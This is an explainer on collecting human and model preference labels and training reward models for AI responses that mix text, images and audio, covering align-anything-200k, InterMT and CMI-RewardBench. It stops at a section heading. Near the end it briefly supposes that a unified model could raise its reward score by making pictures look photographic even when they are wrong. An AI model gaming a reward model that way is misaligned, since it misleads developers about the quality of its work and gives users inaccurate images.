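# Preference data and reward models for AI responses that mix text, images and audio

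## Models that answer in several media, and how preferences train them

Some AI models answer a request with text and pictures together, and a few add speech or other sound. Developers shape these answers partly through human preferences. People compare two responses to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they favoured. Developers worked out most of this procedure on text-only models.

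A response that mixes text and images can have faults that a reviewer would miss by checking only the text, or only one image at a time. Google Cloud's developer documentation page *Generate images with Gemini* gives a sample request for an illustrated paella recipe, which the model returns in one response, with pictures between the steps. Suppose the text tells the cook to brown the chicken, soften the peppers, stir in the rice, pour on the stock and add the prawns at the end. Each instruction is correct, and each photograph is good enough for a cookbook. But the photograph beside the peppers already shows the prawns, the wide steel pan has become a deep casserole by the fourth step, and the last two pictures are almost the same.

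A modality is a medium of input or output, such as text, image, audio or video. A mixed response contains more than one modality. An interleaved response is a mixed response in which text and images alternate in a meaningful order, as in an illustrated recipe. A unified model both understands and generates text and at least one other modality. An any-to-any model is a unified model meant to accept and produce any combination of modalities.

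Real systems fail in similar ways. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *UniWeaver*, asked several open models for a beginner's cooking guide. One left out key steps, another drew shopping lists that nobody could read, and a third repeated much the same scene and instructions. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *IntReal*, measured such faults separately from the quality of each part, on 600 tasks taken from real travel guides, encyclopedia articles, tutorials and stories. They compared open models with Nano Banana 2, a closed Google model:

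| Measure (0 to 100) | Nano Banana 2 | Best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Richness of the text | 90.8 | 28.2 |
| Logic of the text | 97.5 | 75.2 |
| Look of the images | 82.3 | 81.9 |
| Variety between adjacent images | 83.6 | 93.3 |
| Fit of the next image to its context | 76.7 | 87.3 |

The Google model scores much higher on text and slightly higher on the look of its images, but lower on both measures of how the parts relate. For the last row, every model received the same real text and images up to some point and had to draw the next picture. A vision-language model then checked that picture against a list of things the context called for. The 93.3 for variety warrants some caution, because Yu and colleagues trained that model with a reward based on image similarity. An open model they had not trained still reached 88.7.

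### How a model puts pictures into a sequence

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and each new token depends on all those before it. Chameleon, a Meta model from 2024, generates images the same way. An encoder converts an image of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens, each from a fixed codebook of 8,192 entries (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, *MoMa*, 2024). The codebook entries and the text tokens share one vocabulary of 65,536, so the model can write a sentence, produce 1,024 image tokens and continue writing. A decoder then converts the image tokens into an image file (*Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference*, 2024).

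The design needs only one network and one training objective, but it loses detail. An image encoded as 1,024 tokens, each chosen from 8,192 entries, carries at most 13,312 bits (about 1.7 kilobytes), while its raw pixels take up some 786 kilobytes. The survey *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists this loss among the main weaknesses of the approach, along with slow generation, since the model has to predict the image tokens one after another. Emu3.5, a token-based model from October 2025, avoids much of the delay by predicting many image tokens in parallel, which makes it roughly 20 times faster on a single image.

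The alternative is to join the language model to a diffusion or flow component, which starts from random noise and alters the whole picture at once, over many steps, until an image emerges. BAGEL, which ByteDance released in 2025, uses a variant called rectified flow. During training, the developers take a compressed image z and random noise ε and blend them in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

z_t = (1 − t)z + tε

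The network receives the blend and learns to predict ε − z, the direction from image to noise, using a squared-error loss. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and moves in the opposite direction in small steps. The model still generates text token by token.

Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, explain why BAGEL handles both text and images inside one transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In a looser design, the language model passes a small set of vectors to a separate diffusion module. This design trains quickly on little data, but those few vectors must carry everything the picture should reflect. The limit matters when the fifth photograph in a recipe depends on five steps of text and four earlier photographs. BAGEL instead has one set of weights for text and image understanding and another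 for image generation, and both attend to the same sequence at every layer. A finished picture stays in that sequence, so later text and pictures can draw on it.

This difference matters for preference training because several of the training methods below need the probability that the model assigns to a picture it produced. A token model gives this probability explicitly, as the product of the probabilities of the picture's tokens. For a flow component, calculating it takes a lot of computation.

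Both designs are still in use. *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), presents a BAGEL-style hybrid built for interleaved output, with special tokens that mark where each image begins and ends and where the response stops. The model learns to generate these markers as it learns to generate words, so its own output determines when an image appears. *AR-Omni*, by Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), uses the token design, putting text, images and speech into one stream with no diffusion component. Speech alone takes 40 tokens per second, and the team had to give text tokens extra weight in some tasks to keep the longer media from dominating training.

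"Any-to-any" still describes an aim more than what models can do, at least among models whose design is public. An and colleagues list fifteen such models that both take in and produce several modalities. Four of them can output text, images and audio, but none can output all three and video. Commercial developers disclose less. Google DeepMind advertises *Gemini Omni* as a way to create anything from anything, "starting with video", and Google's *Nano Banana image generation* refers to Gemini's "native image generation capabilities". Yu and colleagues, who had no inside access, could not determine whether Nano Banana 2 interleaves text and images within one model or through a chain of separate calls.

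Agents that chain a language model to an image generator are now common. The language model plans and calls tools, so it can write the text, send prompts to the image generator, inspect the results and request a new picture where one is wrong. Chen and colleagues built a workflow that applies the same idea to a single unified model. It plans the steps and a common visual style, generates each picture, checks it against a short list of visible requirements and allows two more attempts if it fails. On their benchmark, the workflow raised BAGEL's score from 27.7 to 58.9 out of 100 with no change to the model's weights. Removing the common visual style lowered the score by 10.7 points, more than removing any other element. Further training on 10,000 worked plans brought the score to 87.1. That last gain probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat, because the training and test tasks come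 from the same twenty families and language models did all the scoring. Only the planning text counted in the training loss, and the part of BAGEL that generates images stayed frozen.

Some models draw by writing code instead of generating images. Willison (2026), in *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, had Gemini 4 Neon design a poster in SVG, a text format for graphics. A training algorithm can treat such a picture like any other text. However, the software in that test did not render the file, so the model could not see its poster, and Willison had to point out a caption that did not fit its box.

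### Preferences, reward models and judges

Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the preferred one. For the paella request, a pair would be two complete illustrated recipes and a rater's choice between them.

People cannot label every response a model produces during training, so developers usually train a reward model on the pairs they have. A reward model scores responses or chooses between them. The scalar kind outputs one number per response, r(A) for response A, and the standard way to connect these numbers with human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

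P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−d)), turns any difference d between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If two recipes have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. If recipe A scores one point higher, the probability that a rater prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten to every score would not change it.

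Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices more probable. The loss for each pair is −log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score, A is the response the rater preferred and B is the other response. If A scores one point higher than B, the loss is 0.31. If A scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other.

The formula assumes that every response can be scored on a single scale. If A leads B by one point and B leads C by one, A must lead C by two. This is a strong assumption for a mixed response. A rater may prefer the instructions in one recipe and the photographs in the other, but the label records only the final choice, not which part decided it.

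A generative reward model outputs its judgment as text, often after written reasoning. In the usual form, described in *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), the model takes the prompt and both responses as input and outputs a token that stands for A or B. Training raises the probability of the token that matches the human label. The *MSRL* model compares two texts about an image, two texts about a video, two generated images or two generated videos. It does not cover comparisons between responses that mix text and images, such as two illustrated recipes.

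A judge is a multimodal language model that scores or compares responses, whether it was trained for this or only prompted. Generative reward models are therefore judges, and so is a general-purpose model asked which of two recipes is better.

### What training does with them

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses by raising the probability of each token in them. In a model like BAGEL, it can also use the flow loss on the images. SFT teaches a format well, but its training data has no comparisons that mark one response as worse than another.

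In best-of-N selection, the model generates N responses, a judge or reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the model's weights, but generating the responses takes N times as much compute. Plain selection can only return one of the responses as it is, so if one candidate recipe has the best text and another has the best pictures, it cannot combine them.

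Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method that trains a model to get higher scores from a reward model. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and another network estimates the expected score. Training makes an answer more likely if it scored above the estimate and less likely if it scored below. PPO's training objective stops improving once a round of updates has shifted these probabilities past a set limit. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because a reward model's scores become unreliable on answers unlike the ones it learned from.

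Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use the additional network. It scores several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, GRPO subtracts the average of 0.5 and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the responses weights of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. When all the scores are equal, the model learns nothing from that prompt. When a response mixes text and images, GRPO has to apply the response's weight to both the text tokens and the steps that produce the images.

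DPO, direct preference optimization, trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It puts the model's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the scores. For a prompt x with preferred response A and rejected response B, the loss is

L = −log sigmoid( β [ log(π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)) − log(π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, and β sets how strongly a change in probability counts. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of A by 5 and lowered that of B by 5. The bracket equals 10, multiplying by β gives 1, and the sigmoid turns this into the model's implied chance that a rater prefers A, which is again 73%. The log-probability of a response is a sum over all its tokens, so a picture of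 a thousand tokens can affect the total far more than the sentence beside it.

The algebra in all these formulas is the same whether A stands for a paragraph or an entire illustrated recipe. But most experience with them comes from responses in a single medium. Which parts of this process still work when a response mixes media?

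## Collecting preferences across text, image, audio and video

In 2024, most public preference datasets covered only text and images. *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou et al., 2024) introduced a broader dataset for any-to-any models, align-anything-200k, with about 200,000 annotated preferences on text, images, audio and video. Hardly any open model could produce all four, so the team collected responses from many models that each produced only some of them.

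### Prompts, responses and routes

The prompts come from 24 existing datasets, which include photo captions, driving footage, descriptions of sounds and requests typed into image generators. Ji and colleagues used multimodal models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite these prompts into harder tests of each medium. For example, the rewritten video prompts focus more on change over time, and the audio prompts focus more on sound quality.

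They then gathered responses from 27 models along eight routes, each a fixed combination of input and output media, such as text in and video out. The table groups the routes by output. Its last column lists what the annotators scored in addition to the three dimensions that apply to every route. Some datasets and models are used for two routes.

| Output | Input | Prompt datasets | Responding models | Added dimensions |
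|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 3 | 8 | Clarity |
| Text | Text and image | 5 | 4 | Clarity |
| Text | Text and video | 5 | 2 | Clarity |
| Text | Text and audio | 4 | 2 | Clarity |
| Image | Text | 4 | 4 | Aesthetics |
| Video | Text | 3 | 4 | Aesthetics, temporal consistency, content coherence, motion naturalness |
| Audio | Text | 3 | 3 | Aesthetics, audio consistency |
| Text and image | Text and image | 2 | 1 | Clarity, aesthetics, cross-modal consistency |

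Only the last route produces mixed responses, and it has the fewest sources. Its prompts come from two datasets, RLHF-V and LLaVA-Instruct-150K, which also supply prompts for the route from text and image to text. Both consist of questions about images that a model can answer in words, so the rewritten prompts had to call for a picture in the answer.

Every mixed response comes from Chameleon-7B, the smaller version of Meta's token-based model. Meta had not released the parameters for generating images, so Ji and colleagues trained the public version on LAION-Art, an image collection, until it could generate images.

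As a result, each mixed pair compares two Chameleon answers. The pairs can teach a reward model to tell this model's better attempts from its worse ones. But they contain few of the differences found between systems, where one writes much better instructions and the other draws pictures that fit the context better. Yu and colleagues measured this kind of difference between Nano Banana 2 and the open models.

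### What the annotators scored

The three dimensions common to all routes concern how well a response follows the instruction:

- Prompt adherence is the degree to which the response contains the elements and themes that the prompt asked for.
- Rule conformity is the degree to which it respects the logic, physics, biology or other science of the situation described.
- Information richness is the depth and detail of the answer.

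Ji and colleagues call these dimensions "modality-agnostic" because an annotator can apply them to a paragraph, a photograph or a recording. The remaining dimensions depend on the medium. Motion naturalness measures whether people and objects in a video move as they would in reality, so it doesn't apply to still images. Temporal consistency covers the transitions between video frames, and content coherence covers whether the events in the clip make sense together. The annotators scored audio on sound quality and on whether tone and rhythm stayed steady.

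Each response received a score from 0 to 3 on every dimension that applied to it, with a written reason. This keeps some of the information that a preference label alone would lose. For example, suppose one paella recipe scores 3 for clarity and 1 for cross-modal consistency, while another scores 2 and 3. The scores show that the first has clearer text and the second has pictures that better match its text, whichever the annotator prefers overall.

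A mixed response receives six scores. Only cross-modal consistency is designed for the combination, and it measures whether text and image agree in content, style and message. The photograph with prawns beside the instruction to soften the peppers would lose points here. The pan that turns into a casserole by the fourth step is harder to score because none of the six dimensions directly compares one image with another, although a strict annotator might treat the change as a breach of rule conformity. Temporal consistency addresses a similar fault, but only in video. The scheme therefore suits an answer with a single picture better than a long illustrated sequence.

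Developers who use the data may not see these scores. Align-Anything's *Template and Dataset Customization*, a guide to the project's software, lists five fields for a record in which the input is text and an image and the output is text: the image, the question, the two responses and a number for the overall choice. A reward model trained on those fields learns only from the overall choice, as in the Bradley-Terry setup.

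### Written feedback, and who wrote it

Annotators also write language feedback on each response, with a critique that describes strengths and weaknesses and a refinement that suggests specific changes. They decide what the critique should cover, write it, add the suggestions and combine everything into one text. For the paella recipe, the critique might note that the second photograph shows an ingredient from the last step, and the refinement might ask for a picture of peppers and chicken only.

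Ji and colleagues added this stage after noticing that annotators agreed less often on plain preferences when text was combined with other media. Agreement was higher with written feedback, which was also used to train a model that critiques new responses.

The abstract of *Align Anything* describes the 200,000 items as human preference data, but people and AI models produced the annotations together. GPT-4o assisted with text and images, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with video and audio. The workload explains why the project used AI assistance. Without it, each of the 45 annotators would have had to judge more than 4,400 pairs. With at least four dimensions and two responses per pair, each person would have given some 35,000 scores, each with a written reason.

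The models that helped with the labelling also supplied some of the responses. GPT-4o was one of four models that answered questions about images, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of two for video and one of two for audio. If either model favours its own style of answer, the labels could reflect that bias. The mixed route avoids this problem because Chameleon wrote all the responses there.

Ji and colleagues compared the AI models' choices with those of ten human annotators on 100 pairs from each route. The models could replace people on some of the medium-specific dimensions, but they matched human choices less well on the multimodal routes than on text alone. Human oversight therefore matters most on the multimodal routes, which the dataset was built for.

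The annotators were experienced, but Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked diversity and may not represent human preferences well. The researchers planned to recruit a more varied group through platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Lack of diversity is a particular concern for dimensions such as aesthetics, which includes the emotional effect of a picture or sound.

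### What "any-to-any" means for this dataset

Text, image, audio and video can form fifteen kinds of output, four with a single medium and eleven mixed. Align-anything-200k covers all four single-medium outputs but only one mixed output, text with image. It contains no preferences on text with audio, such as a recipe with a spoken commentary, on video with a soundtrack, or on answers that combine three media.

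"Any-to-any" accurately describes the collection as a whole, because every medium appears somewhere as input and somewhere as output, but it does not describe the individual responses. The experiments have the same limit. Ji and colleagues trained separate models for different routes and say they could test only individual modalities because there were no open any-to-any models.

Annotators also gave some preferences on other combinations for the benchmark eval-anything. Language models assembled the answers by calling separate image, audio and video generators, and annotators made about 5,000 comparisons of how well two media in an answer fitted together. These labels train a judge for the benchmark and cover only the relation between the two media.

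The licence for align-anything-200k, CC BY-NC 4.0, allows people to share and adapt the data with credit, but not for commercial purposes. The project's code has the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so a company may use the code to train a commercial model, but not the preference data.

Ji and colleagues said they aimed to expand the dataset to millions of items. The release log on the project's code page, PKU-Alignment's *Align Anything* (2024), runs to April 2025. For 2025 it lists GRPO training, several tutorials and support for more models, but no new version of the 200,000 preferences. Newer preference datasets from other projects cover conversations that mix text and images, or add audio to reward model training.

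### Human labels and model labels compared

Align-anything-200k blends human and AI judgments, which makes it hard to tell what each contributed. *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which studies generated music, keeps the two separate. A request may combine a text description, lyrics and a reference recording, but the response is always audio, so the results don't cover responses that mix media.

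CMI-Pref and CMI-Pref-Pseudo contain pairs of music pieces generated with 23 music models and commercial services. CMI-Pref has 4,027 pairs labelled by 31 human annotators. CMI-Pref-Pseudo has about 110,000 pairs labelled by Qwen3-Omni, a model from Alibaba that accepts audio. Each pair in both datasets has one label for which piece is better music and another for which follows the request better.

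The human annotators had to read the request before listening, so that they would not invent a justification afterwards. They chose which piece was better music and which better fit the request, rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 5, and explained their choices in one to three sentences, preferably citing moments in the recording. In 718 of the 4,027 votes, about 18%, they chose different pieces for the two questions, and they were less confident in these cases.

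The annotators also listened to each piece for a median of 13.5 seconds, while the median piece lasted 30 seconds. They often chose before hearing a piece to the end, so they could miss a fault late in a long song. A person rating a long illustrated answer could skim it in the same way.

Qwen3-Omni judged 129,545 pairs twice, the second time with the two pieces in reverse order. Ma and colleagues kept a label only if, for both questions, the model chose the same piece both times or called a tie both times. This removed about 15% of the pairs. The filter removes verdicts that depend on the order, but not errors that the model makes consistently. On the human-labelled test pairs, Qwen3-Omni chose the same piece as people only 60.4% of the time for musical quality, where guessing would give 50%.

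Its labels also distinguish musical quality from fit to the request less well than people's do. The two labels matched in 91% of cases, compared with about 82% for people. A general impression of each piece may have influenced both. If AI labellers do the same with illustrated recipes, good writing could raise the score for how well the pictures match the text, though this can't be tested with the music data.

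Ma and colleagues then trained the same kind of small reward model on different labels. The test was how often it agreed with the human choice on 500 pairs kept out of training:

| Training labels | Musical quality | Fit to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels only | 71.0% | 71.8% |
| Human labels only | 75.0% | 69.3% |
| Model labels, then human labels | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Softened model labels, then human labels | 77.8% | 74.0% |

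Training a reward model on about 3,500 human-labelled pairs worked roughly as well as training it on 110,000 pairs labelled by Qwen3-Omni. Human labels were more useful for judging musical quality. Qwen3-Omni's labels were perhaps slightly more useful for judging fit to the request, but that difference may not be real, because with 500 test pairs chance can easily move a figure by two points. The reward model trained only on Qwen3-Omni's labels matched people's judgements of musical quality much better than Qwen3-Omni itself did, probably because the filter had removed the least stable verdicts and random errors partly cancelled out over so many pairs.

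Combining the two sources clearly helped only after Ma and colleagues softened the model's labels. An ordinary label treats the preferred piece as certain to win, which under the Bradley-Terry formula pushes the two scores apart without limit. They replaced the targets of 1 and 0 with 0.9 and 0.1, so the loss is lowest when the scores differ by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points. Without this change, the reward model made wrong predictions with high confidence. Its average loss on human-labelled pairs could exceed 1.2, compared with 0.69 for a model that gave every pair even odds.

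Reward models trained on human labels also predicted other listeners' preferences better than those trained on model labels. Ma and colleagues tested their reward models on 1,340 votes from Music Arena, a public website where visitors compare generated music. Training on model labels alone gave 64.3% accuracy, human data alone 71.3%, and both together 73.4%. The human data included expert ratings from an older collection, MusicEval, so the improvement can't be attributed to CMI-Pref alone.

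The reward model first learned from Qwen3-Omni and agreed with it on about 80% of test pairs. After it was trained on human labels, that agreement fell to 63.7% on musical quality and 68.4% on fit to the request. Adding 40,000 labels from a second AI source, Google's Gemini, brought only minor gains.

The number of model labels also mattered. When Ma and colleagues used only 4,000 of them before the human labels, accuracy was 72.6% on musical quality and 66.4% on fit to the request, slightly lower than with human labels alone. Accuracy improved as they added more, up to about 64,000, and then levelled off. They suggest using more than ten model-labelled pairs for every human-labelled one. That ratio comes from one labeller and one kind of output, and a weaker labeller might need a different ratio.

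## Collecting preferences on conversations that mix text and images

In align-anything-200k, each label applies to an answer to a single request. But a user who receives an illustrated recipe may ask for a version without seafood, or for a better picture of the third step, and the next answer has to fit everything that came before. In *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected human preferences on such conversations. Several of them had also worked on align-anything-200k.

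The InterMT dataset has 15,604 opening questions, about 52,600 conversations and 32,459 human-labelled preference pairs. About 42% of the conversations have five or more turns, each consisting of a user message and the model's answer. The average conversation contains 5.33 images.

### Seed questions and simulated users

The team started from about 100,000 examples that combine images and text. About 72% came from public datasets, including align-anything-200k, 23% from websites such as WikiHow and Pinterest, and 5% from the researchers themselves. The team used GPT-4o to assess whether each example would lead to further questions, for example because the request was vague or the task had several steps. They also used it to help filter the examples and rewrite them into opening questions, called seed questions.

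After the seed question, multimodal language models wrote both sides of the conversation. At each turn, the model playing the user could end the conversation or choose a type of reaction, such as an emotional response, a challenge to the answer or the next step of a task. Several models then proposed ten follow-up questions, and the workflow kept one to three that were well formed and not too similar.

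Simulated users may ask different things from real ones. *Real or Robotic* compared 100,000 pairs of text dialogues, in which a person talked to the assistant in one and a language model did in the other, and found fairly low similarity. InterMT is meant to capture preferences that change during a conversation, as when someone sees the vase a model has drawn and asks for it in another position. But its annotators judged conversations that models had already written, so their labels record which answer served the simulated user better, but not what the annotators would have asked for next.

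### How the agents built an answer

The answers came from agents built on seven models, ranging from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the small open model LLaVA-1.5-7B. They worked in four steps:

1. The language model writes the text and inserts a marker with a short caption wherever a picture should go.
2. GPT-4o reads the marker and its context and chooses a tool, which can generate a picture, edit an existing one or search the web for one.
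3. A program scores the candidate pictures and selects the best.
4. From more than ten complete answers, the workflow keeps between two and four.

Repeating this produces a tree of conversations. If each turn keeps two follow-up questions and three answers, every branch splits six ways, giving 216 paths after three turns. The team produced at least eight conversations per seed question, or about 125,000 in total, then removed more than half of them because they had irrelevant images or questions that strayed too far.

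The program in step 3 gives a picture's technical quality more weight than its fit to the caption:

total = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × match

The quality score combines resolution, sharpness, contrast, colour and brightness, each rescaled so that the best candidate gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Sharpness makes up a quarter of this score, so it adds 0.175 more to the total for the sharpest picture than for the blurriest. The match score comes from CLIP, a model that rates the similarity of a picture and a text from −1 to 1. The program converts this rating to a scale from 0 to 1, so an advantage of 0.2 in similarity adds only 0.03 to the total. A sharp photograph of the wrong ingredient could therefore easily beat a softer photograph of the right one, although GPT-4o and Gemini later checked whether the pictures were consistent with earlier turns.

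Chen and colleagues used agents to produce the answers because multimodal models at the time were poor at interleaving text and images. If two recipes both have unreadable pictures and missing steps, a preference label shows only which one is less bad. Agents could produce answers good enough to differ in more useful ways, such as whether the pictures follow the order of the steps.

### What the annotators scored

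Thirty full-time annotators scored each turn from 0 to 3 on four local dimensions and chose the better of two turns. They then scored entire conversations on five global dimensions and chose the better conversation.

| Level | Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Image-text consistency | Whether the text and pictures in this turn match |
| Local | Visual quality | Whether the picture looks natural and free of distortion |
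| Local | Contextual coherence | Whether the answer follows from earlier turns without contradicting them |
| Local | Text quality | Whether the text is clear, correct and well organised |
| Global | Context awareness | Whether the model keeps track of the conversation |
| Global | Helpfulness and completeness | Whether the user ends up with everything requested |
| Global | Crucial steps | Whether the key steps are present and in order, such as drawing a cat's outline before colouring it |
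| Global | Image-text consistency | Whether text and pictures match throughout |
| Global | Style coherence | Whether pictures keep the same style and subject without repeating each other |

Style coherence compares pictures with one another, which none of the dimensions for mixed responses in align-anything-200k does directly. The paella pan that turns into a casserole would lose points, and so would the two nearly identical pictures at the end. But one rule weakens the measure by automatically giving 3 for style to any conversation with an image in only one turn, while a conversation with five pictures gets that score only if the pictures merit it.

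The annotators also wrote language feedback, as they did for align-anything-200k. A separate team reviewed their work, and the researchers audited a sample. Annotators could withdraw questions they found impossible to grade. Their instructions gave creative writing as an example, because it has no objective standard. So InterMT probably contains fewer of the questions on which tastes differ most.

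Scores for image-text consistency and visual quality were positively correlated, with a coefficient of up to 0.81. Chen and colleagues infer that people need to see each medium clearly before they can judge the combination. An attractive picture may instead have raised both scores, and the correlation alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### When local and global labels conflict

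Suppose two conversations start with a request for a paella recipe without shellfish, because a guest cannot eat it:

| Turn | Request | Conversation A | Conversation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An illustrated recipe without shellfish | Includes prawns, with a sharp photograph | Uses chicken and beans, with a dull photograph |
| 2 | How the pan should look with the stock in | Clear text and a sharp photograph, prawns visible | Clear text and a blurred photograph, no prawns |
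| 3 | A picture of the finished dish | Attractive, prawns visible | Plain, no prawns |

A rater who considers the prawns only in the first turn will prefer B in that turn, but will prefer A in the second and third turns for its better photographs. The rater should still prefer B for the conversation as a whole, because the guest can't eat A's paella. Two of the three local labels then contradict the global label.

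A rater who penalizes A for the prawns in every turn will prefer B throughout, and the conflict disappears. But A then loses three comparisons because of one mistake, two of them for answers that were consistent with the recipe already given. If the rater counts the mistake only once, a reward model trained on the second and third turns could learn that a good photograph matters more than a requirement the user stated earlier.

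InterMT's guidelines settle only part of this. Local image-text consistency compares text and pictures within a turn, so the prawns do not count against A's second answer on that dimension. Contextual coherence is less clear, because A's second answer agrees with the model's earlier recipe but not with the user's request, and the guidelines do not rank one above the other. A strict rater could mark down an answer that apologised and took out the prawns, because it would contradict the earlier recipe.

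InterMT scores each turn separately from the whole conversation, so a good turn in a poor conversation keeps its high scores. Chen and colleagues describe conversations in which individual answers scored well while the style drifted or the model left out key steps.

### Predicting the labels

Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of scalar reward model on these preferences, starting from open Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Both kinds use the Bradley-Terry loss. The turn-level kind compares two answers that follow the same conversation:

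L = −log sigmoid(r(A, h) − r(B, h))

Here h is the conversation so far, including the user's latest message, A is the preferred answer, and B is the other answer. Both answers follow the same h, so comparing them largely avoids the question of how often to count an error in h. It still leaves open whether an answer that repairs the error should be preferred to one that continues it.

The conversation-level kind compares two complete conversations, C and D, that grew from the same seed question s but had different first answers:

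L = −log sigmoid(r(C, s) − r(D, s))

In this case the simulated user's later messages can also differ, because they are replies to different answers. A conversation may win partly because its user asked easier questions.

The team trained on 90% of the data and tested on the other 10%, and no seed question appeared in both parts. Training on turn-level preferences captured human preferences better than training on conversation-level ones. Reward models trained on one level could also predict labels on the other, and models trained on conversations predicted turn labels better than the reverse. Chen and colleagues suggest that preferences about a whole conversation are more stable, while preferences about a turn depend more on its immediate context.

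The reward model released on PKU-Alignment's *InterMT* page scores each turn of a conversation. Chen and colleagues report that it is consistent with human judgements 75% of the time.

The researchers studied the effect of conversation length by training reward models on the first k turns and testing them on later ones. They kept the amount of data and computation equal, so models that saw more turns did not get more training. Training on more of the earlier turns improved accuracy on a later turn, but the benefit shrank for turns further ahead. Chen and colleagues offer several reasons, including that early turns become less relevant as a conversation goes on. The mix of tasks may also change, since fewer than half of the conversations reach a fifth turn and the simulated user could end a conversation when the topic ran out.

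They also tested general-purpose models as judges, without training them on InterMT. The table shows the range of the models' average results, with and without a request to give reasons. A correlation of 1 means a judge's scores rise and fall exactly in line with the human scores, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

| Task | Single turns | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two (accuracy) | 50–54% | 51–55% |
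| Scoring from 0 to 3 (correlation with human scores) | 0.18–0.24 | 0.09–0.19 |

Guessing would be right half the time, so these judges were of little use for comparisons. Chen and colleagues conclude that models judge turns better than whole conversations. The correlations support this, but mean accuracy on comparisons is about 53% for both turns and whole conversations. All the judges date from 2024 or 2025, and current models may do much better.

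Exact matches with human scores can make a judge look better than it is. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the same text-quality score as the human annotators in 83% of cases, yet the correlation between their scores was only 0.17. This can happen when most answers are well written, because a judge that gives nearly all of them a 3 will usually match the human score, but its scores won't identify the worse answers.

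The judges did better at identifying which steps in a conversation were essential and whether the user's original task was complete. The best score was 4.38 out of 5. GPT-4o graded the judges' responses against explanations written by people, and three human experts reviewed each grade.

### Using agent data to train a unified model

If a developer used InterMT's reward model to train a unified model such as BAGEL, the reward model would score answers from a system quite unlike the agents it learned from. An agent writes its text before it has the picture, so the text may describe something the picture doesn't show. It may also place a web photograph beside a generated illustration. A unified model draws all its own pictures, but it may repeat a scene or produce unreadable lettering, as open models did in their cooking guides.

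InterMT's filters worsen this mismatch by removing many weak images and incoherent conversations. Such failures are common in a unified model that still needs training, and the reward model was probably trained on too few of them to score them reliably.

Image search introduces another difference. *LLM-I* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that unified models can produce only synthetic images and struggle when a picture has to be factually accurate or precise. An InterMT agent asked about the Alhambra could find a photograph of the actual palace. If annotators often preferred such photographs, the reward model may have learned to favour a photographic look. A unified model could then raise its score by making its pictures look more like photographs, even if the building was wrong. The problem is smaller for a system like LLM-I, which trains an agent to choose between image search,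 generation, editing and code, so its answers resemble InterMT's much more closely.

The held-out tests in InterMT cannot measure the mismatch, because the same agents produced the training and test conversations. MMRB2, a later benchmark for judges, also uses agent responses. A developer could test for the mismatch more directly by asking people to compare pairs of answers from the unified model itself, then counting how often the reward model gives the preferred answer a higher score. The developer would need to repeat the test during training, since the unified model's answers change as it learns.

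## How much human raters disagree

Two people comparing the same two illustrated recipes often prefer different ones. Ji and colleagues measured how often this happens in align-anything-200k, using ten annotators and 100 pairs from each of the dataset's eight routes. Agreement is the percentage of comparisons in which two choices match, so random guessing would give 50%. The last column shows agreement when annotators gave language feedback as well as a preference.

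| Input | Output | Preference only (%) | With language feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 73.2 ± 2.1 | 74.1 ± 1.2 |
| Text and image | Text | 62.5 ± 7.3 | 70.5 ± 3.4 |
| Text and video | Text | 62.1 ± 5.7 | 67.2 ± 1.8 |
| Text and audio | Text | 61.8 ± 6.9 | 68.6 ± 2.4 |
| Text | Image | 63.2 ± 6.3 | 69.2 ± 2.2 |
| Text | Video | 60.8 ± 4.6 | 65.8 ± 1.2 |
| Text | Audio | 58.7 ± 5.8 | 64.3 ± 1.7 |
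| Text and image | Text and image | 62.7 ± 7.7 | 68.3 ± 2.1 |

Agreement was at least ten points lower wherever the request or the answer included anything besides text. Annotators agreed about as often on answers that mixed text and images as on images alone. With only 100 pairs per route, differences of two or three points mean little. Also, eight models supplied the text answers but only Chameleon supplied the mixed ones, and two answers from the same model may be harder to tell apart.

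It is unclear whose choices these percentages compare. The paper's table caption refers to "human preference agreement", which suggests that Ji and colleagues compared annotators with one another. But in the main text they say they wanted to check the dataset against human preferences, and in the appendix they describe a comparison between AI and human choices. They also don't define the ± figures, which may show how much annotators varied.

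### What 63% agreement implies about a label

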